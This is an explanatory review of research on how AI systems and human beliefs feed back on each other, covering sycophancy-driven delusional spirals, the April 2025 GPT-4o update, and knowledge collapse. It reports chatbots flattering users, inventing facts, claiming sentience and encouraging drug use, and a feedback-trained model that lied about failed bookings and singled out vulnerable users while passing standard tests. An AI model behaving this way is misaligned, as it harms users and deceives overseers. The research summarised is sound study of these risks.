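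In each round, every simulated person stated a belief in under ten words and consulted the authority, which had access to the group's beliefs. The person then updated their belief, following an instruction such as to have "moderately high trust" in the authority. Another language model rated each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

The group converged on an extreme position, near 0.1 or 0.9, on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues report the same result across eight runs. In the run about Ginsburg, the beliefs started in two clusters, with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had converged to about 0.9.

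It is hard to know how much of this came from the loop. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority had expertise and that they must take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex, which would push a group towards agreement at one end of the scale. The same language model also simulated all 100 people, so they may have drifted towards an opinion the model already favoured. Because every run converged, the simulation can't show where a threshold might lie. It also can't show convergence on a falsehood, because questions like Ginsburg's legacy have no agreed answer.

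### Looking for the loop in ChatGPT conversations

To look for the loop among real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), users agreed to share their conversations, which date from April 2023 to May 2024. The version used in the lock-in study had about 838,000 conversations from 167,062 users.

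The researchers had a language model extract over five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts as the leaves and broad themes near the root. They measured diversity by repeatedly picking two concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contained both. Two concepts about school exams share a small branch, but the smallest branch containing both an exam and a religious festival may be the whole tree. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

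If newer versions of ChatGPT feed people's earlier ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall faster (or rise more slowly) when the website switches to a newer version. The data covered three such switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three.

The evidence becomes weaker on closer inspection. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, only two of six diversity measures showed a significant downturn, and a third showed an upturn that narrowly missed significance. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for date, language and other differences. Each version update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

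Over the whole period, moral, political and religious concepts became less diverse in GPT-4 conversations but more diverse in GPT-3.5 Turbo ones. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have moved some tasks from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts. Among heavy users, diversity tended to fall the more they used ChatGPT, while among light users it tended to rise, perhaps because newcomers keep discovering new things to ask. Another possible reason is that light users who found ChatGPT unhelpful stopped using it.

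A new version can change what people talk about for many reasons unrelated to their earlier beliefs, such as being better at one kind of task. Three dates are too few to rule this out, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. Automated use is another problem. Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, and found stronger support for their hypotheses when they left them in, so any they missed may have helped the result. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that templated conversations like these made up 39% of a later and larger version of WildChat.

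The measure also tracks topics rather than beliefs, since two people who argue opposite sides of abortion mention much the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. The WildChat results are compatible with a feedback loop but don't show whether its gain is above 1.

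### When a model updates faster than people talk

Acemoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that people keep collecting evidence. Each person receives one private signal at the start, which is right on average but noisy. After that, people repeatedly replace their belief with an average of their contacts' beliefs and the output of an AI system, which in turn learns from everybody's beliefs. One round follows the rules

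AI's output (next) = ρ · AI's output + (1 − ρ) · weighted average of people's beliefs

person's belief (next) = (1 − β) · average of contacts' beliefs + β · AI's output

The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of updating. A higher ρ means slower updating, because the AI keeps more of its old output. This ρ is unrelated to the ratio ρ in the previous section. The reliance β is the weight a person gives to the AI. Everybody eventually agrees, and the best possible consensus is the plain average of all the original signals.

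Suppose the majority of a population is twice as large as the minority. Two people from the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups, a tendency called homophily. The majority's influence on the consensus should ideally be 2/3, or 0.667. Without AI it is higher, because people with more contacts have more influence, and a majority member has 11 contacts for every 7 a minority member has. The majority's influence is therefore (2 × 11)/(2 × 11 + 7) = 22/29, or 0.759.

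Now suppose everyone relies on the AI for half of each update (β = 0.5). The formula in the paper then simplifies to a mixture:

majority's influence = w · 0.759 + (1 − w) · training weight

with w = 29(1 − ρ)/(53(1.5 − ρ)). The training weight is the share of attention that the AI gives to the majority's beliefs. If it matches the majority's share of the population, 2/3, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) gives w = 0.09 and an influence of 0.675. Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) gives w = 0.35 and an influence of 0.699.

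| Training weight on the majority | Updating | Majority's influence | Distance from 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 2/3 | slow | 0.675 | 0.008 |
| 2/3 | fast | 0.699 | 0.032 |
| 1/2 | slow | 0.524 | 0.143 |
| 1/2 | fast | 0.591 | 0.076 |

An AI that updates slowly mostly repeats its first output, which it calculated from people's beliefs before they had talked to anyone. One that updates quickly keeps recalculating its output from those beliefs as the majority's extra contacts skew them. With a training weight of 2/3, the first output was already right, so slow updating is better.

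With a training weight of 1/2, the order reverses. The first output now gives the minority too much weight, and a slow AI preserves that error and does worse than no AI. A fast AI absorbs the majority's extra influence from the network, which partly cancels the error. The influence changes continuously with ρ, so the speed of updating has no tipping point in any given population.

### A threshold for the designer

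The threshold appears only when a designer has to choose a training weight without knowing the population. If the weight is again 2/3, but the majority hardly uses the AI (β = 0.05) and the minority relies on it heavily (β = 0.9), the majority's influence is 0.724 with slow updating, which is still better than 0.759. With fast updating it is 0.797, so the AI makes things worse. The AI keeps exposing the minority to the majority's current views, while the majority is barely influenced in return.

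Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that bring the consensus closer to the ideal than it would be without AI, for every combination of reliance levels in the two groups and every level of homophily in a given range. They prove there is a threshold ρ* below which essentially no training weight meets this condition and above which a range of weights does. They also show that ρ* is at least 0.5 if the range of homophily is wide enough.

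The paper's formulas also give the range. The next table uses the same two-to-one population and homophily of 5, but each group's reliance can take any value between 0 and 1.

| ρ | Training weights that always help |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | none |
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.597 to 0.602 |
| 0.9 | 0.583 to 0.691 |
| 0.99 | 0.576 to 0.751 |

The first such weight appears at a ρ of about 0.69, and the range then widens gradually. If the designer doesn't know the homophily either, and it could be anywhere from 5 to 41, the threshold rises to about 0.98. Replacing half of the AI's old output would take 34 rounds of conversation among people at ρ = 0.98, compared with two at ρ = 0.69. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much the designer doesn't know, and a decent survey of who uses the system could lower it a lot.

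The test is also very strict. It rejects a weight that helps in nearly every population if it hurts in just one, such as a population where the minority believes almost everything the AI tells it and the majority ignores it. A company might reasonably accept that risk. In the original example, where both groups rely on the AI equally, a wider range of training weights actually improves on having no AI when updating is fast (0.47 to 0.76) than when it is slow (0.56 to 0.76).

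If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large, a training weight above 0.8 on the majority makes the consensus worse however quickly the AI updates, and more homophily increases the harm. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when training favours the minority, with a weight below 1/2, and reliance is low, the AI helps only at intermediate levels of homophily. When the groups mix freely, the majority has little extra influence to correct, so the AI overcorrects. When they hardly mix, the AI becomes the main link between them and its bias dominates.

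The case for slow updating depends most on the assumption that all the information arrives at the start. An AI then loses nothing by ignoring what people say later, because they learn nothing new from the world. If the lake's temperature changed every week, an AI that kept 98% of its old output each round would be badly out of date, and the designer would have to weigh the risk of outdated output against the distortion that faster updating could cause.

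### Several small systems instead of one

Acemoglu and colleagues also ask whether a single AI should learn from everyone. They consider two topics, each known to only one group, such as local hospitals in one region and local industry in another. Each topic has its own local aggregator (a specialised AI or a local newspaper, for example) that learns only from the group that knows the topic. Both groups use both aggregators, but each group relies more on the one for its own topic.

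Local aggregators provably improve the consensus on both topics compared with having none, at any speed of updating. Replacing them with one global system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic, because a global system has a single training weight. A higher weight on the majority improves the consensus on the topic the majority knows about and worsens it on the other.

Suppose that, with fast updating, each of the same two groups has a reliance of 0.5 on the aggregator for its own topic and 0.3 on the other aggregator. Then 91% of the informed group's knowledge reaches the consensus on the majority's topic, and 69% on the minority's. Without any aggregator, the shares are 76% and 24%. With the global AI from before (a training weight of 2/3 and a reliance of 0.5), they are 70% and 30%. In the last two cases, the shares add up to 100% because any influence one group gains is lost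 by the other.

These numbers probably overstate how much local aggregators help. In this model, people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero and defend it like any other opinion, so a consensus without aggregators is bound to be poor. Real people can say that they don't know and listen to someone who does. The result also requires somebody to know in advance which group is informed, which is easy for a question about local hospitals and much harder for a disputed political question.

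### Adding up evidence or averaging opinions

The models differ most in what people do with an AI's answer, which is why trust has a tipping point in the lock-in model but not in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Users in the lock-in model add the chatbot's precision to their own, so the total can grow without limit. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people take a weighted average, so giving the AI more weight means giving their contacts less. Because the weights always sum to 1, the consensus stays between the lowest and the highest of the original signals, however much people rely on the AI.

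Retraining more slowly would do little to prevent lock-in, because the gain doesn't depend on retraining speed and so would stay above 1 if it was already there. The final error would shrink somewhat, since people would collect more readings during each round trip.

The consequences of crossing a threshold by accident also depend on which one a company crosses. If the gain passes 1, a population that would have learned the truth keeps an error. If ρ falls below ρ*, the population's beliefs shift only slightly, and they may improve if the training weight suits the people who use the system. The company loses only the assurance that its choice of weight would help any group of users.

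A simple experiment could show which model is closer to how people behave. Suppose someone is 80% sure of an answer, and a chatbot they trust as much as themselves independently gives it a probability of 80%. A person who averages the two stays at 80%, while a person who treats the two as separate evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and becomes 94% sure.

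## Chatbots that agree with their users

People who treat a chatbot's answer as separate evidence can also go wrong within a single conversation, without any retraining, if the chatbot tends to agree with whatever they say, which researchers call sycophancy. In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people very sure of outlandish beliefs.

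In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe Torres's case and ask whether the same thing could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

### One conversation, round by round

In their main example, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

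1. The user states an opinion, picking it at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot gathers two facts, such as news headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring safety. (If vaccines were dangerous, the chance would be 2/5.)
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives the reply that best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
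4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot always reports facts at random.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. Very few did with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). The share was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising to one half at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines.

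The rules are simple enough to work out why. A reply that favours safety multiplies the user's odds by 3/5 divided by 2/5, which is 1.5, and a reply that favours danger divides them by 1.5. Moving from even odds to 99% certainty therefore takes 12 more replies in one direction than in the other. If b is the user's current belief that vaccines are safe, the chance that the next reply favours safety is

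0.6 · (1 − π) + π · b

For a user who is almost certain of the falsehood, b is close to zero, which leaves 0.6 · (1 − π). This is above one half only if π is below 1/6, in which case even this user hears more evidence for the truth than against it and eventually recovers. When π is above 1/6, the false belief sustains itself, and the conversation has two stable outcomes, certainty of the truth and certainty of the falsehood. The border between their basins of attraction is at b = 0.6 − 0.1/π.

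The table applies these rules to conversations without a time limit. The simulated shares should be somewhat lower than those in the table at low values of π, because some users would need more than 100 rounds to reach 99%.

| Sycophancy rate π | Border (belief in the truth) | Users who ever become 99% sure of the falsehood | Users who end up with the falsehood for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | 0% |
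| 0.1 | none | 3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model has a tipping point at a sycophancy rate of 1/6, but the share of users who spiral doesn't jump there. Crossing that rate only affects people who are already convinced of the falsehood, and hardly anyone is convinced when the rate is that low.

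If an update lowers π from 0.5 to 0.2, a new user has only a 5% chance of ending up with the falsehood for good. A user who had already become 99% sure of it has a 56% chance of never recovering, even though both now talk to the same chatbot. This is hysteresis in an individual, and a company that measured only the new version's effect on new users would miss it.

### Predicting one user and predicting many

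Chandra and colleagues plot ten randomly chosen conversations at π = 0.8. The users start out identical, but some quickly become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. The outcome depends largely on the first few replies. The user has a 3% chance of ending up believing the falsehood if the first three replies all favour safety, and a 94% chance if all three favour danger.

A large group is much easier to predict. In a batch of 10,000 conversations with π at 0.5, the share of users who spiral would typically differ from its expected value by only about half a percentage point. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves an extreme version of this contrast between the group and the individual. If a chatbot always picks examples that fit the user's guess, the population's average belief doesn't move, while each individual grows more and more certain. The row for π =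 1 has the same pattern, since half the users go each way.

However, even the group forecast requires a good estimate of π, because the share of people who never recover more than triples as π rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

Mistakes alone do less damage than agreement. Chandra and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that makes random claims with probability π, whatever the user thinks. Fewer users of the random chatbot spiralled at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, its replies favour the truth only half the time, and about 23% of its users would become 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with half of the sycophantic chatbot's users. At π = 0.5, without a time limit, the figures are 9% and 31%. All of the 9% would recover, because 55% of the random chatbot's replies favour the truth however deluded the user is.

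The model must greatly overstate how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of roughly 50% to 70% for leading chatbots, and at those rates the table shows a third or more of users ending up deluded. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if the 300 documented cases are a tiny fraction of the total, far fewer than 150 million people lost touch with reality.

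One reason is that people rarely start out undecided. At π = 0.5, a user who starts out 92% sure of the truth has about a 0.14% chance of ending up believing the falsehood, compared with 31% for one who starts at 50%. People also learn from other sources. Each independent fact per round that a user gets from elsewhere raises the tipping point by 1/6, so it is 1/3 with one such fact, and no chatbot could trap a user who gets more than five. In this model, a person who has cut ties with their family, as Torres did, has lost much of their protection.

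### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would prevent spiralling. Their sycophant could report only true facts but still chose the one that best fit the user's opinion. Fewer users spiralled than when it could make things up, but the share still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

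When this chatbot is sycophantic towards a user who is convinced of the danger, it reports a fact in favour of safety only if both of its facts favour safety, which happens 36% of the time. If it is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds, the chance that a reply favours the truth is 0.6 − 0.24π. This falls below one half when π exceeds 5/12 (about 0.42), well above the old tipping point of 1/6. The share of users who ever reach 99% confidence falls from 31% to 6% at π = 0.5, and from 50% to 15% at π = 1.

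But much of this improvement depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With three, the tipping point drops to 0.26, and with ten it is 0.168, barely higher than for a chatbot that lies. A real chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts to choose from on most questions, so checking its claims for accuracy may do little to prevent spirals.

The second remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user initially considers every value of π equally likely, then infers both π and the truth about vaccines from the replies. Far fewer of these users spiralled. The share was still significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined for π of 0.6 and above, because such frequent agreement is easy to notice. Users who notice it stop learning from the chatbot,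 and their confidence stays near 50%.

Chandra and colleagues correctly conclude that even an informed, perfectly rational user is vulnerable, but the risk is smaller than that suggests, because probability theory limits how often such users can be misled. If users start from even odds and correctly understand how the chatbot works, at most 1 in 99 of them will ever become 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the sycophancy rates they considered possible. Anyone who acts on 99% certainty has to accept a similar error rate from any source. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small share of a very large user base is still many people, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

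When the researchers combined the two remedies, the share of users who spiralled was again low, but it rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. Surprisingly, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts misled warned users more often than one that invented them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them, so users take longer to recognise the sycophancy.

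Real people may benefit less from a warning than the model's users, who lower their trust by exactly the right amount as soon as the evidence justifies it. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, and so did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Neither man adjusted his trust that way, and both kept spiralling.

### Experiments with people

Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a sycophantic chatbot and half to a critical one. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group felt about one point more in the right than the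 critical group and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects there were larger. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to their judgement of the conflict. Neither did whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, although they trusted the AI less.

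These experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves, rather than the sycophantic one making them more sure. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone choosing between two chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the author in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had decided that the author was in the wrong.

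*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also includes an experiment whose task has a right answer. The 557 participants tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule. A sequence like 8-10-12 seems to confirm the narrower guess, while 2-8-14 refutes it.

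When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot chose them without special instructions about which to pick, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. Participants did no worse with a chatbot that was told to flatter them but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The harm seems to have come more from the chatbot's choice of examples than from its tone. The truthful sycophant in Chandra's model also misleads people through its choice of examples.

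*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to observe a spiral. They show that agreement moves people in the direction the model assumes, but not whether it would have kept moving them for 100 rounds.

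People also prefer chatbots that agree with them. Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again. If a company trains its next model on such ratings, it creates a second feedback loop that runs from one model update to the next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a change of this kind on 24 April 2025, when it began to roll out its sixth major update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

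To update a model, OpenAI has it write replies to prompts, scores the replies with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

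Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on prompts that covered mathematics, coding, personality and other areas, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who received the model seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

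The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first public explanation, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

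The version that won the A/B test did so because its users came back more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. The article also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic.

### Whether the update tipped anything

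OpenAI wrote that the changes may have contributed to "tipping the scales". A tipping point in the sense used so far would mean that sycophancy stayed low until the weight on user ratings reached some level, and then jumped. A small example shows how such a jump could happen and how it might not.

Whether a small increase in w, the weight training gives to user ratings, tips a chatbot into flattery depends on how much prompts differ from one another. Suppose the model can answer every prompt either honestly or with flattery. Users rate the flattering answer one point higher, while the main reward signal favours the honest one by a margin that varies from prompt to prompt. Training then favours flattery on every prompt where w is larger than the margin. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 switches another 5% of answers from honest to flattering. If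 the margins all lie between 0.30 and 0.35, the same increase switches every answer.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, or any measure of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth or how small the change was. Users noticed the new behaviour within days, but that is weak evidence of tipping because companies release updates one at a time. Even if the behaviour changes gradually as the weights change, users see a sudden difference when an update is released.

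Reports about earlier versions suggest that the shift was gradual. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, Altman and other executives were already receiving a wave of puzzling emails from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, also had problems with sycophancy.

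The rollback doesn't settle the question either. It was no test for hysteresis, because OpenAI didn't return to the old weights and continue training. It replaced the model with a stored copy of the previous one, which would have worked in any case. (Users have no stored copy, so the rollback may have done little for people who had already become convinced of something false.)

Reward weights may be only part of the explanation. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train versions of the model with different reward weights and with each of the other changes switched on or off, then measure how sycophantic each version is. OpenAI may already have some of this information. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports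 that 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy in June 2026.

The episode also provides little evidence about whether the loop between ratings and training amplifies itself. OpenAI would have had to collect new ratings of the sycophantic model's responses and train the next model on them, but it withdrew the update after a few days, before the loop could repeat.

### Training on ratings from a vulnerable minority

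Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated such a loop over several rounds. In each round, a small language model, Llama 3 8B, talked to users played by other language models and was then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The newly trained version talked to the simulated users in the next round.

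The researchers set up four kinds of conversation, in which users talked about personal problems, booked tickets, asked for advice on risky actions or discussed politics. In all four, some harmful replies earned better ratings than good ones, and the model learned to give them within a few rounds. For example, when a booking failed, the model learned to say it had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error.

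In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, for instance, to keep taking drugs, while behaving properly with the other 98%. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group got smaller.

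Suppose a harmful reply earns a model one point with a vulnerable user and loses it one point with anyone else. If the model has to treat all users alike, harmful replies raise its total score only when more than half of users are vulnerable. Personalisation removes this threshold, because a model that can tell the two groups apart can raise its score by giving harmful replies only to vulnerable users, however few there are. The majority's good judgement then no longer protects them.

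It also makes the problem harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better but could backfire. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead subtly talked people out of booking.

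In 2024, the main objection was that the ratings were simulated. Real ratings have since pushed in the same direction, both in Cheng's experiments and, by OpenAI's account, in its update. Neither case shows a model singling out a small minority of users, though. An A/B test that compares only average ratings would probably miss this behavior, since 98% of participants would see nothing unusual.

### Chat logs of people who spiralled

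The vulnerable minority is easier to study in the records of people who did fall into delusional spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the model was known, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched human readers' labels 78% of the time.

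More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or it may tend to come up in conversations that would have been long anyway.

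All 19 people had spiralled, so the logs can't show how common spirals are, or whether people who didn't spiral received just as much flattery. A chatbot may also merely repeat delusions that a person would have had without it.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this last possibility on logs from 19 people. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model has four separate effects: the user's on the user, the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the chatbot, and the chatbot's on the user. Leaving out the last of these made the model fit significantly worse.

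Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded by half in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. It took 2.5 turns to fade by half and grew as delusional messages accumulated. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier messages had multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. With a typical user, that would raise the chance from about 7% to at least 36%.

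Chandra's model leaves this effect out, because the chatbot there reacts only to the user's latest opinion. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot can keep a delusion going even if it no longer tries to please anyone, simply by staying consistent with what it wrote before. Starting a new conversation might then help more than arguing with the chatbot, unless it remembers earlier conversations. (OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.)

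These results show which messages tend to follow which, but not what caused them. If a user spends an evening on a theory about a sentient machine, the topic alone will produce runs of delusional messages on both sides, and these may appear as influence in the statistical model. An experiment would settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce delusions in people. Their analysis also doesn't establish whether the loop's gain is above 1, so a spiral may need new input from the user to keep growing.

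Newer chatbots behave better in such conversations, but not consistently, and sycophancy can evidently rise from one version to the next. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 of these users and had various models write the chatbot's next reply. On a group of behaviours related to delusions, such as endorsing them or claiming to be sentient, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, the later GPT-4o about 50%, and the much later GPT-5.4 only 15.6%. Other companies' models varied just as much, and larger or newer ones weren't reliably better.

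Conversation length also mattered. For GPT-5.4, every 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. When the researchers placed another 350 messages before the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that uses only short conversations would therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

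The replays don't include the feedback loop. Each new reply was scored and discarded, and the next excerpt continued with what the original chatbot and the user had written. GPT-5.4 was therefore always joining a conversation in which another chatbot had already encouraged the delusion. If it had been there from the start, its first replies would have been different, and the user's next messages might have been too. In Chandra's model, a difference of three early replies can determine where the user ends up, so the replays may understate how much a less sycophantic chatbot would help.

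## Assistants so accurate that people stop learning

A chatbot can do harm in the long run without flattering or misleading anyone. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug and posts an explanation online that other people can use for years. If an assistant fixes the bug in a minute, the programmer saves an afternoon, but nobody gets the explanation.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues build a model around this side effect. Better advice in the model helps everybody at first, but it can also shrink the knowledge a community shares, sometimes to nothing. This model is separate from their model of an AI that averages people's opinions.

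### Learning for oneself and for others

In each round, a new group of people faces a task with two parts. One is a general question with the same answer for everyone, such as how a disease works. The other is about their own case, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. In the simplest version, people succeed only if they get both parts right.

When people make an effort to learn, they learn about their own case and also add a little to the general knowledge that everybody shares. In a large community, one person's contribution is too small to benefit that person noticeably, so people make the effort only to learn about their own case.

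Shared knowledge encourages effort, because a doctor who misunderstands the disease gains little from examining the patient closely. Accurate advice about the patient discourages that effort, because it already gives the doctor much of what the examination would reveal.

Shared knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and new software appear. If X is the precision of shared knowledge (how sure people can be of the general answer), it changes by the rule

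X(next) = 1 / (1/(X + new knowledge) + drift)

The drift is how far the right answer moves in a round. New knowledge is proportional to people's effort and to the number of people who share what they learn. More shared knowledge leads to more effort, which produces more shared knowledge, so this loop amplifies changes in either direction.

### Two regimes

The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the reward falls by 10%, effort falls by 19% with an elasticity of 2, and by 65% with an elasticity of 10.

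Without any shared knowledge, nobody makes an effort, so zero shared knowledge is always a steady state. It is unstable if the elasticity is below 4 and stable if it is above 4. Suppose shared knowledge is already very low and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people actually make only halves, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 10, their effort falls to 1/32, so knowledge keeps shrinking. The threshold is 4 because the effort needed and the effort made then both fall to a quarter.

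Below 4, a community with any shared knowledge ends up at the same high-knowledge state. Above 4, if the advice isn't too accurate, there is also an unstable middle state, and a community that falls below it loses all its shared knowledge. More accurate advice brings the high and middle states closer together until they meet and disappear, like the two nonzero states in the worked example at the start.

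The table applies the model's equations to two communities that are identical without AI and differ only in elasticity. An accuracy of 1 means the advice tells people as much about their own case as they would have learned by themselves without AI. The border is the unstable state. All the numbers are illustrative, because Acemoglu and colleagues don't fit the model to data.

| Accuracy of advice | Chance of knowing the general answer, elasticity 2 | Chance of knowing the general answer, elasticity 10 | Border, elasticity 10 |
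|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 96% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| 1.1 | 95% | 0% | none |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0% | none |
| 3.0 | 74% | 0% | none |
| 4.0 | 53% | 0% | none |

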